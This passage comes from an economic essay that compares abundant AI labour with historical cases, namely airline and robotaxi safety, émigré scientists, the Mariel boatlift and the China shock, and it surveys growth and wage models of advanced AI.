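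Lack of money may not be the whole explanation. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. They were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. That pattern would fit managers who economise on safety when a financial target is just within reach. Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, although it is arguably the most important quality they offer. Passengers can compare fares much more easily than they can find out how often an airline services its engines.

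The effect Rose found is real but small, and the general improvement in aviation safety far outweighed it. Her result still supports part of the worry about haste, because weak airlines under pressure took more risk despite federal inspection.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA's oversight failed badly when Boeing was competing with Airbus. Airbus was offering airlines a more fuel-efficient jet, the A320neo, and Boeing responded by fitting larger engines to the 737, a model first certified in 1967. The engines changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of two sensors on the outside of the aircraft.

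Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months investigating the Boeing 737 MAX. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes heavy financial pressure to compete with the Airbus model. It found that managers' efforts to cut costs, keep to the schedule and avoid slowing the production line sometimes put safety at risk.

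In 2013 Boeing chose not to present MCAS as a new function, because that could have raised costs and led to closer checks and more pilot training. One engineer later questioned MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on in error, and he judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines were based on pilots responding within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers about the test, and most pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

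The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to do much of its checking. In a 2016 survey of these employees, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure. The arrangement resembles the one under the steamboat law of 1838, in which inspectors depended on the owners they inspected for their income. The FAA did not analyse MCAS in detail itself until after the first crash.

That crash happened on 29 October 2018, when a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta and all 189 people aboard died. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 the same fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so,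 and kept it grounded for 20 months.

Competition is only part of the explanation. Boeing's engineers also made wrong assumptions about how pilots would react, and Lion Air had a poor safety record of its own. An FAA review drafted between the crashes concluded that Boeing had followed the rules, which suggests the rules were weak. Boeing's mistakes cost it billions of dollars, according to Levin (2020) in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*. The prospect of such a loss makes a firm more careful only if its managers believe an accident could happen, and Boeing's managers had dismissed or played down the warnings.

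### Cruise and Waymo

Competition worked better between two operators of driverless taxis. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise was also expanding quickly into other cities.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later and said the company had not at first disclosed the dragging. Cruise soon took its cars off the road across the country, and its chief executive resigned. The company later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. In December 2024 General Motors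 stopped funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

Waymo had offered driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area since 2020 and expanded more gradually. By early 2026 it was providing several hundred thousand paid rides a week. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re analysed its first 25 million driverless miles and found about 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers would have produced over the same distance. Waymo took part in the study, but insurance claims are harder to overlook than incidents in a company's own records.

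Waymo's record since then is more mixed. In December 2025 it recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, many of them in Austin, Texas. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and federal regulators opened an investigation. Waymo stayed in business and kept its cars on the road while it changed the software.

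Cruise lost its market through haste, while the more careful firm kept growing. But this is a single pair of companies, and General Motors said it left because expanding was expensive and competition was growing. Concealment probably damaged Cruise as much as the accident did. The case does show how quickly a firm can lose its market when a regulator can revoke its permit. Cruise lost its permits after one serious injury, whereas Congress took 28 years after the New York explosion of 1824 to pass an effective steamboat law.

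### When competition and safety agree

In all four cases, customers could see the accidents but not the weakened iron, the postponed maintenance or the software that relied on one sensor, so competition rewarded safety mostly after people had died. AI labour is even harder to judge. A company soon notices when an agent wipes its files, but a patient whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim may never learn that an AI system made the decision, and a flaw in a program can go unnoticed for years. When AI drives cars or runs machinery, its failures are about as visible as a burst boiler, but many of its failures in office work are harder to see.

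A firm is also more careful with risks that it bears itself. An airline loses an aircraft and many of its bookings after a crash, whereas a steamboat owner lost the boat but seldom paid for the deaths. With AI labour, who bears the risk depends on the use. A firm that uses agents to write its internal software has good reason to test the programs, because it suffers most of the damage from a bad one. When a firm uses agents to screen tenants or answer patients, outsiders bear most of the harm, and the supplier of the model may bear none of it unless a contract or a court makes it pay.

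Liability can shift those costs back to the firm, but the steamboats show how easily it fails. It works only if owners can pay, victims can trace the harm, and juries are willing to convict. The large companies that sell and use AI can pay, but a small firm that runs thousands of agents, like a steamboat partnership, can do far more damage than it could compensate.

Insurers could help by charging careless firms more, provided they can estimate the risk. They have decades of accident records for airlines and human drivers, but AI models change every few months. Because copies of one model share its mistakes, claims could also arrive from many firms at once. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard policy wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. Insurers had similarly pulled back from covering boiler explosions by 1842.

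The clearest difference between the good outcomes and the bad ones is whether an independent inspector could stop the machine. Steamboat inspectors had that power after 1852, and California had it over Cruise. The steamboat inspectors of 1838, however, depended on fees from the owners, and the FAA relied on Boeing's own staff. Most AI labour has no independent inspector. Driverless taxis need permits in California, and regulators review some medical software, but a firm can generally give an AI agent a bookkeeper's work without anyone's approval. AI developers also do much of the safety testing of their own models.

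The harm from a fault also depends on how far it spreads before someone corrects it. When one steamboat's boiler failed, the next boat's might still be sound. Every 737 MAX had the same flaw, which is why the FAA could predict 15 more crashes from one cause. Copies of one AI model likewise share their flaws. Many of their errors can be undone, since a firm can pay a claim late or restore a file from a backup, but it cannot take back leaked medical records. The supplier can also correct or withdraw a faulty model within hours, far faster than Boeing could repair its fleet. But a firm can switch the model off and keep working only if it still employs people who know how to do the work.

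## Sudden arrivals of workers and scientists, 1933 to the 2010s

Because AI labour can do many kinds of work, its arrival may be more like a wave of new workers than a new machine. Economists have studied two waves of scientists who came to the United States, a wave of mostly unskilled refugees, and a wave of goods made by workers who stayed in China. They have also estimated what the United States gained when it let more of its own people into skilled professions.

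### Chemists who fled the Nazis

In April 1933 the new Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, who included university professors. By 1941, German and Austrian universities had dismissed 93 of their 535 chemistry professors and lecturers. Of those 93, 26 went on to work in the United States.

Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, used patents to measure what American chemistry gained from the émigrés. They compared 60 US patent office technology classes in which at least one émigré held a patent with 106 in which only other German chemists did. The second group serves as a control in case Americans were catching up with German chemistry in general. In the émigrés' classes, patents by American inventors, excluding the émigrés' own, rose from 149 per class a year before 1933 to 287 afterwards. In the other classes they rose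 from 218 to 249. After adjusting for the age of each field and some other differences, Moser and colleagues estimated the gain at 75 patents per class a year, or 31%.

The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow. To check this, Moser and colleagues looked at the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, wherever those chemists later went. The chemists had not chosen these fields with America in mind. This method gives a larger gain, of 71%, possibly because antisemitism kept the émigrés out of the most promising areas. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

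The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. When Moser and colleagues allowed for each field's earlier trend, many of their estimates for single years were no longer statistically significant. Also, 75 extra patents a year in each of 60 classes comes to about 4,500 a year, which is a lot to credit to 26 professors, even if some patents count in several classes. At least 34 younger German chemists also came, so the increase in the professors' fields probably reflects a wider migration.

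The gain came from people who were new to these fields, and about three-quarters of the additional entrants had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Established American inventors who had worked mostly in the émigrés' fields became, if anything, slightly less likely to patent again. Some of the new inventors learned directly from the émigrés. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré had 8 patents in these classes before 1933 and 568 from 1933 to 1970. The gain took time and was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s.

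### Opening the professions

A country can also gain talent by making better use of the people it already has. White men made up 94% of American doctors and lawyers in 1960, but only 62% in 2010. *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues, 2019) argues that women and Black men cannot have become so much more gifted at medicine and law in fifty years, so many who would have been good at these jobs in 1960 must have been doing something else.

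In their model, people differ in what they are good at, and each person chooses the occupation that offers the most after allowing for barriers such as discrimination by employers and obstacles to getting an education. If law firms turn away a woman who would have been an excellent lawyer, she may become a competent typist, and a less able man takes the job she would have had. Hsieh and colleagues inferred how high the barriers were from the jobs each group held, with white men as the comparison group. They then calculated how much less the economy would have grown if the barriers had not come down.

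They conclude that better use of talent accounts for 20% to 40% of the growth in market output per person between 1960 and 2010. An earlier version of the paper put it at 15% to 20% of the growth in output per worker. Nobody can observe an America in which the barriers stayed up, so the estimate depends heavily on the model. Market output also leaves out unpaid work at home, so when a woman takes a paid job, the statistics add what she produces there but don't subtract the housework she no longer does.

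Even the lowest of these figures is large, which supports the abundance case's premise that skilled work is scarce and valuable. But the change took half a century, so universities, hospitals and law firms had time to grow. The new doctors and lawyers also kept their own salaries.

### Soviet mathematicians

The clearest evidence against the abundance case comes from mathematics. Soviet mathematicians worked for decades in near isolation. The authorities opened their letters from abroad and made them get special permission to publish in other countries, so Soviet and American mathematicians came to specialise in different fields. In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. Few people expected the Soviet Union to collapse, so Americans had not chosen their fields with Soviet competition in mind.

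After the collapse of the Soviet Union, 336 Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States, which already had 29,392 active mathematicians. Between 1992 and 2008 the newcomers published an average of 27 papers each, compared with 7 for the Americans. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) measured how closely each American's mix of papers across 63 fields had matched the Soviet mix, then compared Americans whose work overlapped a great deal with those whose work overlapped little.

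American mathematicians who worked in the fields where Soviet mathematicians were concentrated published less after 1992. Someone whose mix of fields exactly matched the Soviet mix would have published about 2.2 fewer papers over 17 years, a third of the average American mathematician's output. Most Americans overlapped much less and had smaller declines. The quarter with the most overlap also wrote roughly a fifth fewer papers in the top tenth by citations. Young mathematicians were the most likely to stop publishing.

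To find out whether the country as a whole gained, Borjas and Doran used American mathematicians' careers up to 1991 to predict how much those mathematicians would have published over the next eight years.

| Papers per year, 1992–99 | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Americans with most overlap | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Quarter with least overlap | 901 | 1,253 |
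| Soviet émigrés | none | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 |

The total was slightly below the prediction, and a different calculation for the years to 2008 put it slightly above. Neither gap is statistically significant. In *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science* (2014), Borjas and Doran describe the overall effect as mainly distributional, with the émigrés' papers taking the place of papers that Americans would have written.

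The main reason is that the number of jobs hardly changed. American departments that award doctorates in mathematics had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, and the leading research departments shrank. Harvard asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in America, and all refused. A department that hired a Soviet mathematician had one post fewer for everybody else. In 1991–92, people from eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took 13% of new faculty jobs. Unemployment among new American doctorates in mathematics had reached an unprecedented 12%. Some of those who missed out went to colleges where they had less time for research, or to Wall Street.

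Readers also had limited attention, and journals had limited space, so an editor could accept a better paper only by rejecting another. Data from other countries suggest that both limits mattered. In the ten countries with the most mathematicians, local mathematicians in Soviet-style fields lost more output where more émigrés had settled, and also where the locals had published in journals shared with the rest of the world.

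Some Americans gained a good deal. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had asked colleagues about a problem for 20 years before he found a Soviet visitor who knew how to approach it. Americans who wrote papers with an émigré avoided the fall in highly cited work. But more of their colleagues stayed away from the newcomers' subjects, and Borjas and Doran (2015) found in *Cognitive Mobility* that American mathematicians moved out of the fields that received many émigrés.

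These results may understate the benefit. If journals print a fixed number of papers, counting papers cannot show whether the papers got better. Citations were higher than predicted, though not by a statistically significant amount, and Borjas and Doran accept that there is a weak case that the theorems became slightly more interesting. Their totals also leave out Americans who first published after 1989, and in chemistry the gain came mainly from such newcomers. The results for students are not encouraging, however. Students of Soviet advisers published more than others, but only 3% of students had one, and students of Americans in Soviet-style fields did worse than before.

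Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016) point to another effect in *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*. Research teams grew fastest in the subfields where the Soviets had been strongest, including in countries other than the United States. Agrawal and his colleagues think the new ideas gave each mathematician more to master, which made collaboration more useful. People still needed jobs to work on these ideas, even though the ideas themselves could spread without anyone losing a job.

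### The Mariel boatlift

Between May and September 1980, about 125,000 Cubans sailed to Florida from the port of Mariel. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Immigration and Jobs*, roughly half of them stayed in Miami, which raised the city's labour force by 7% in five months. Most had few skills, so the supply of workers for low-paid jobs rose by more than 7%.

Card (1990), in *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market*, compared Miami with four other American cities and found virtually no effect on the wages or unemployment of less-skilled workers. That was true of Black workers and even of earlier Cuban immigrants, who were probably the closest substitutes for the new arrivals.

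George Borjas, who also studied the mathematicians, later challenged this result. He looked only at non-Hispanic men who had not finished high school, because they competed with the refugees most directly, and found that their wages in Miami had fallen by 10% to 30%. But the survey that he and Card both used included very few such men in Miami. Clemens and Hunt (2019) show in *The Labor Market Effects of Refugee Waves* that the share of Black men in this small sample rose sharply at about the time of the boatlift, for unrelated reasons. Black men earned less on average, so the average wage could fall without anyone taking a pay cut. Borjas replied that wages still fell after he adjusted for race, and that they had recovered by 1990. Giovanni Peri and Vasil Yasenov compared Miami with a combination of cities whose wages had moved in the same way before 1980, and found no clear fall.

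Most of the evidence suggests that the average worker in Miami lost little or nothing. The data are too limited to show what happened to the least educated workers.

One explanation for how Miami absorbed so many refugees so fast is that they needed housing, food and haircuts as soon as they arrived, so they created work as well as competing for it. Lewis (2008) tested two others in *How Did the Miami Labor Market Absorb the Mariel Immigrants?* He found little sign that Miami's factories had switched to goods that need a lot of unskilled labour. But employers there seem to have adopted computers more slowly, much as the linen makers of Ulster kept their hand looms while wages were low.

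### The China shock

Chinese factory workers competed with American ones without moving to America. The United States gave China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) describes how Chinese exports then put intense pressure on American makers of textiles, furniture and other goods. The same economists had earlier estimated that the Chinese share of American spending on goods rose from 0.6% in 1991 to 4.6% in 2007.

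That is a small share of the whole economy, but the losses were concentrated in certain towns. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) compared commuting zones (groups of counties where most people both live and work) whose industries faced a lot of Chinese competition with zones whose industries faced little. Between 2000 and 2019, the competition reduced the share of adults with manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points, more than half of the total fall. Few of these people found other work, and about 86% of the loss showed up as a lower share of adults with any job.

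Autor and colleagues found that few workers changed industries or moved to places with more jobs, although economists had generally expected them to. They also found that low-paid workers lost the most. The growth in Chinese competition levelled off in 2010, but employment rates and incomes in the hardest-hit places were still lower in 2019 than they would otherwise have been.

The same economists and two colleagues later followed individual workers as well as places. After 2010 the hard-hit areas added more jobs in services than they had lost in manufacturing, but young people and immigrants filled most of them. The former factory workers mostly stayed where they were and never fully made up their lost earnings. Automatic dialling had likewise harmed existing telephone operators far more than the young women who came after them.

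The main dispute is over how much the country as a whole gained or lost. Comparing places cannot show this, because cheap Chinese goods helped shoppers everywhere. Autor and colleagues tried to allow for this benefit, and even with generous estimates of it, they found that average real incomes fell in a substantial share of commuting zones. The other zones presumably gained, so these results are compatible with a gain for the country overall.

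### Why the results differ

The newcomers did the least damage where the amount of work could grow. A chemical company could open another laboratory, and the patent office did not limit how many patents it granted. Miami's builders and restaurants could hire more people, and the refugees became customers too. Mathematicians, however, needed university posts, and neither universities nor foundations funded many more. An American furniture factory also could not easily find new buyers once a Chinese factory sold the same table for less.

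People also lost more when the newcomers did the same work. Americans in Soviet-style fields published less than expected, while those with the least overlap published more. The émigré chemists brought knowledge that was scarce in America, which made it worthwhile for others to enter their fields. The earlier Cuban immigrants in Miami are an exception, since they competed closely with the refugees but apparently lost little.

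The harm from an influx depends on whether it comes faster than people can adapt, not just on its speed. The refugees reached Miami in five months and had little measurable effect on most workers, while Chinese competition grew for about a decade and did lasting harm. A furniture maker in his fifties, for example, may never find another job that pays as well. The benefits of new talent also tend to come later than the competition. The Soviet mathematicians competed for jobs at once, but the émigré chemists had their largest effect about 20 years after the dismissals began, mainly through people who had not been inventors when the chemists arrived.

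### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI labour differs from all these newcomers, mostly in ways that make the historical results look too reassuring. Migrants spend much of their wages where they live, but an AI system earns no wages. The money a firm pays for it goes to the companies that supply the model, the chips and the electricity, and they may spend it far from the people who lost work. In this respect AI labour is more like Chinese factories than Cuban refugees, and the factories did more harm to the places that had to compete with them.

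Migrants also come in limited numbers. Miami gained perhaps 60,000 people once and then had years to adjust, whereas the supply of AI labour can keep growing for as long as its owners can buy more computing power. The effect of a 7% increase in one city's labour force is a poor guide to the effect of a 100% increase across a whole country, or of a second increase that follows before anyone has recovered from the first. A migrant also has to earn enough to live on, which limits how low a wage he can accept, but the price of AI labour can fall as computing gets cheaper.

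Existing workers in these episodes could often avoid competing with the newcomers by changing what they worked on. An American who worked on differential equations could switch to a topic that few Soviets had studied. Such a switch is harder with AI because it can do so many kinds of work.

An AI system doesn't need a professor's salary or an office, so the shortage of posts that held back the Soviet mathematicians need not limit how much mathematics it produces, which favours the abundance case. A university might still hire fewer mathematicians because of AI. But the other limit that Borjas and Doran describe, the time people have to read new results, would become tighter because there would be far more to read.

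American chemistry gained because the émigré chemists attracted new people to the field and taught some of them, and those people were still inventing decades later. AI could do the same if it helps more people enter skilled work, for example as a cheap and patient tutor. But if firms give AI the simple tasks beginners used to learn from, fewer people may enter skilled work.

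## Abundant AI talent in models of growth and wages, 1998 to 2026

A few hundred émigré scientists were enough to boost American chemistry and crowd American mathematics. Economists who model advanced AI estimate what would happen if the supply of such talent had no fixed limit. Their estimates range from almost no change in growth to an economy that doubles every 18 months, and most of the disagreement comes from a few assumptions.

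### Hanson's machine workers

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson estimated from long-run trends that the world might switch to a much faster kind of growth in about 150 years. In September 1998 he announced a formal model, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. A later version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, works through a numerical example.

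In this model, output comes from human labour, computers, and other capital such as factories and roads. Computers intelligent enough to replace a person cost too much at first, so nobody builds them. Ordinary computers complement people, and wages rise as the economy grows. Once computers are cheap enough, firms build machine workers as fast as they can use them. Growth in either period follows

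growth of output = (g + a × n + c × p) ÷ (1 − b − c)

where g is the yearly improvement in general technology, n the growth of the human population and p the yearly fall in computer prices. The weights a, b and c measure how strongly output depends on human labour, other capital and computers. Hanson sets g at 1%, n at 1.5% and p at about 35%, so that computer prices halve every two years.

| | Human labour (a) | Other capital (b) | Computers (c) | Yearly growth | Output doubles in |
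|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before machine workers | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| After machine workers | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 45% | 18 months |

Growth rises tenfold because computers, the input whose price falls fastest, replace human labour, which grows slowly. Wages halve every two years along with computer prices, since no employer will pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work. People could still grow richer if they owned a constant share of the machines. Wages would rise again if customers insisted that people do some jobs. With a weight of 0.05 for such jobs, output would double every 27 months.

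### How AI could produce more ideas

Hanson's basic model adds workers and leaves the pace of invention unchanged. Later versions of the abundance case expect the largest gains from research. A worker can serve only so many customers, but everyone can use a new idea at once. The simplest idea production function is

new ideas per year = S × A^φ

where S is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas, and φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of ideas, S ÷ A^(1−φ). If φ is below 1, this rate falls as ideas accumulate, unless the number of researchers rises. In that sense ideas get harder to find.

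If φ is 0, for example, a team of a given size adds the same amount of knowledge every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. Once the total has doubled, it takes twice as many researchers to keep knowledge growing at the same rate. The number of researchers therefore limits growth in the long run, and a country can turn only so many of its people into researchers. AI lifts that limit because its owners can add researchers by adding computers.

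In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), the researcher Carl Shulman describes a world in which the number of outstanding AI researchers goes from 10,000 to 10 million or more. If the number of researchers in every field rose a thousandfold and nothing else slowed their work, the stock of ideas would at first grow a thousand times as fast. Growth would return to its old rate once that stock was a thousand times as large if φ were 0, but only ten times as large if φ were −2. The size of the gain therefore depends on how quickly discoveries get harder, even if AI supplies all the researchers anyone could want.

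Shulman starts with the human brain, which runs on 20 watts. If computers became as efficient as brains, and people captured 5% to 10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, there would be enough energy for 50,000 brain-equivalents of AI per person, with some left for robots. Working around the clock at $100 an hour, they would do about $44 billion worth of skilled work per person each year. He doesn't expect such work to keep its present price. The figure shows how far today's economy is from physical limits, but not how soon anyone could approach them.

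In 2024, Dario Amodei described abundant AI talent as a "country of geniuses" in a data centre. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models how such talent would affect existing knowledge workers. In the model, routine workers answer questions by extending what people already know, so they do well only on familiar questions. Geniuses can also answer unfamiliar ones, though this gets harder the further a question is from existing knowledge. When AI geniuses arrive, human geniuses move to the most novel questions. In the long run, managers give AI the familiar questions as well, and routine workers may lose all their work if AI becomes nearly as efficient as a human genius.

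Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a paper first circulated in 2017, let machines take over research one task at a time. Their function is

new ideas per year = A^φ × F(B × K, C × S)

where K is capital, including computers, and F combines the work of machines and researchers. B and C show how much each contributes, and they change as machines take over more tasks. If machines take over some tasks and then stop, the economy becomes richer but its long-run growth rate stays the same, because the remaining tasks still need researchers. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth is permanently faster, since the same researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

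If machines do all the research, S drops out and the function becomes K × A^φ. New ideas raise output, the extra output pays for more machines, and the machines find more ideas. As long as φ is above 0, income becomes infinite in finite time. No real economy could do that, so the result means growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) also assumes that machines do all the research, but he finds no explosion. In his model, computing power grows at a fixed rate, however rich the economy becomes. If it grows by 20% a year and φ is −1, technology improves by 10% a year and output grows by a steady 30% a year. Whether full automation leads to an explosion therefore depends partly on whether a richer economy can build chip factories and power stations ever faster.

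### What one scarce task can do

Most of these results need machines to do every task, or nearly every one. Suppose that progress in medicine depends equally on designing drugs and testing them on patients. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. Above 1, medicine could advance without limit on new designs alone. At 0.5, output is

Y = 2 ÷ (1/D + 1/T)

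where D is the amount of design work and T the amount of testing. If both start at 1, so does output.

| Design work (D) | Testing (T) | Output (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2.00 |

Unlimited AI designers only double output, and the first tenfold increase in designers provides most of that gain. The bottleneck is less severe if people can change jobs. If equal numbers of people had worked on design and testing, and all the designers moved to testing, the amount of testing (T) would double and output would quadruple.

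The same formula applies to a whole economy. The next table assumes that AI does unlimited work on a given share of all tasks, while the amount of other work stays the same.

| Share of tasks that AI does without limit | Output at an elasticity of 0.5 | Output at an elasticity of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.005 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.19 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1.8 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 3.2 times |

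Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises an article by Charles Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 paper. In one of Jones's illustrations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which is half of all inputs, and GDP rises by 19%, the figure in the table for an elasticity of 0.2.

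Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electrification, antibiotics and the internet did not raise that rate, although without them it might have fallen.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fitted a model of this kind to American data. They calculate that productivity in private business would have grown 87% less between 1950 and 2023 if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950. Better machines helped mainly because firms kept finding new tasks for them. In their model, if AI continues the historical pattern, yearly growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite, but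 not until around 2060. One weakness is that Jones and Tonetti had to ask ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year, a measurement they call heroic.

### Autonomy and the stock of problems

A task can also stay scarce because nobody lets AI do it alone. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, treats work as a stock of problems to solve. He argues that who earns money when AI becomes plentiful depends on whether there are enough problems to keep the computers busy and whether AI can work on a problem without a person.

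| Situation | What is scarce | Who earns the income |
|---|---|---|
| More problems than computers can handle | Computing power | Owners of computers, and people whose work saves computing power |
| Spare computing power, but every problem needs a person | People's time | Workers, whose wages become more equal |
| Spare computing power, and AI can work alone | Problems to solve | Whoever controls the problems, and the few people who can solve what AI can't |

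Radiology fits the middle row. Demand for radiologists and their pay have reached record highs because hospitals still want a person to handle unusual cases and take responsibility. This is despite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton saying in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, and AI beating them on some tests a year later. Jones adds that automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise wages by making the remaining tasks more valuable. Wages fall if AI does the whole job, as it may for taxi drivers.

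Firms can also create new problems for AI to solve, but someone has to turn each messy need into a task that AI can attempt, by supplying the data, specifying the result and checking it. Suppose a solved problem is worth $100 and AI solves 80% of those it attempts, so an attempt is worth $80 on average. If preparing each problem costs $30, firms keep adding problems until all the computers are busy, and people's work keeps its value because it saves computing power. If preparation costs $90, firms add none, and people who know less than the AI lose their jobs. Garicano's condition implies that cheaper checking and clearer liability rules would protect jobs as well as raise output.

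Restrepo instead divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or live theatre, can stay the same without limiting growth. He assumes that computing power grows without limit and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as the ability to do any kind of work given enough computing power, exists. Machines then come to do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

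In Restrepo's model, nobody can earn more in the long run than it would cost to have computers do the same work. If an hour of a lawyer's work takes $30 of computing, clients will pay the lawyer at most $30. That limit eventually levels off while the economy keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. How suddenly people lose out depends on what held automation back. If computing power was scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If computing power was already plentiful and AI lacked only the skill, pay for that skill can drop as soon as AI acquires it.

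### If few tasks stay out of reach

Those who expect faster growth reply that AI and robots will soon be able to do most of the tasks an economy needs. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts general-purpose robots around the end of this decade and yearly growth of at least 30% by 2040, whereas the fastest scenario from Jones and Tonetti reaches 13%. Bayesian Investor argues that the low elasticity stops mattering once the scarce tasks no longer need people, because firms can then build more of whatever is short. Energy would still limit growth.

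Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti spread innovation evenly over all tasks, whereas real firms would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. The model also leaves out AI that improves AI, and digital workers whose numbers can grow through investment.

Shulman argues that computers have raised growth so little because until recently they did only a small share of tasks, such as arithmetic, and more arithmetic soon stops being useful. The world's computers also still have much less total capacity than its people's brains. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that all the world's computers could perform about 10^21 operations a second. Even on the lowest estimate he uses for one brain, the world's people together have thousands of times that capacity.

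The data that Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, so they can't settle this dispute. But their formula suggests that the optimists' forecasts will be hard to meet. At an elasticity of 0.2, unlimited AI in 90% of tasks doesn't even double output, so the remaining 10% matters more than further progress in the rest. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may resist automation for decades include rewiring a renovated building, comforting a confused patient at night and playing professional sport. Unlike more professional sport, electricians are essential to sustained growth. The 30% forecast therefore depends heavily on robots, which still need better hardware, as Bayesian Investor acknowledges.

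### Ten times the labour

Fast growth need not mean high wages. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* starts from a standard formula for output, which with common values for its exponents is

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where K is capital, such as factories and railways, and L is labour. The wage is what one more worker adds to output, which shrinks as labour grows if capital stays the same. Suppose AI workers who can do everything people do raise the supply of labour tenfold. The table counts output before they arrive as 100.

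| | Before AI | Ten times the labour, same capital | Ten times the labour and capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 464 | 1,000 |
| Income of capital owners | 33 | 155 | 333 |
| Earnings of AI workers | 0 | 278 | 600 |
| Earnings of human workers | 67 | 31 | 67 |

If labour grows tenfold and capital stays fixed, output rises about 4.6-fold and the wage falls by about 54%. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage is unchanged. So wages depend on whether factories, roads and power lines can grow as fast as the number of AI workers. Epoch AI doubts that they can at first. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. Better technology could also prevent the fall in wages, but with capital fixed it would have to make the whole economy 2.15 times as productive.

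Land is harder to expand than capital. If land had an exponent of 0.1, the wage would fall by 21% even if labour and capital both grew tenfold. Technological progress has more than offset this effect since the Industrial Revolution, and Epoch AI thinks it may continue to for many years after AGI. But productivity can't rise for ever, since growth of even 1% a year would multiply it by about 10^129 over 30,000 years. Once technology stops improving, more AI workers push wages down towards the cost of running one more of them, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person.

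Epoch AI's essay puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. These odds are a personal judgement, not a result of the formula, and also allow for laws protecting human jobs and for customers who prefer people. Abundance and lower wages are compatible in the formula, since output more than quadruples in the same case where the wage halves.

### Comparative advantage

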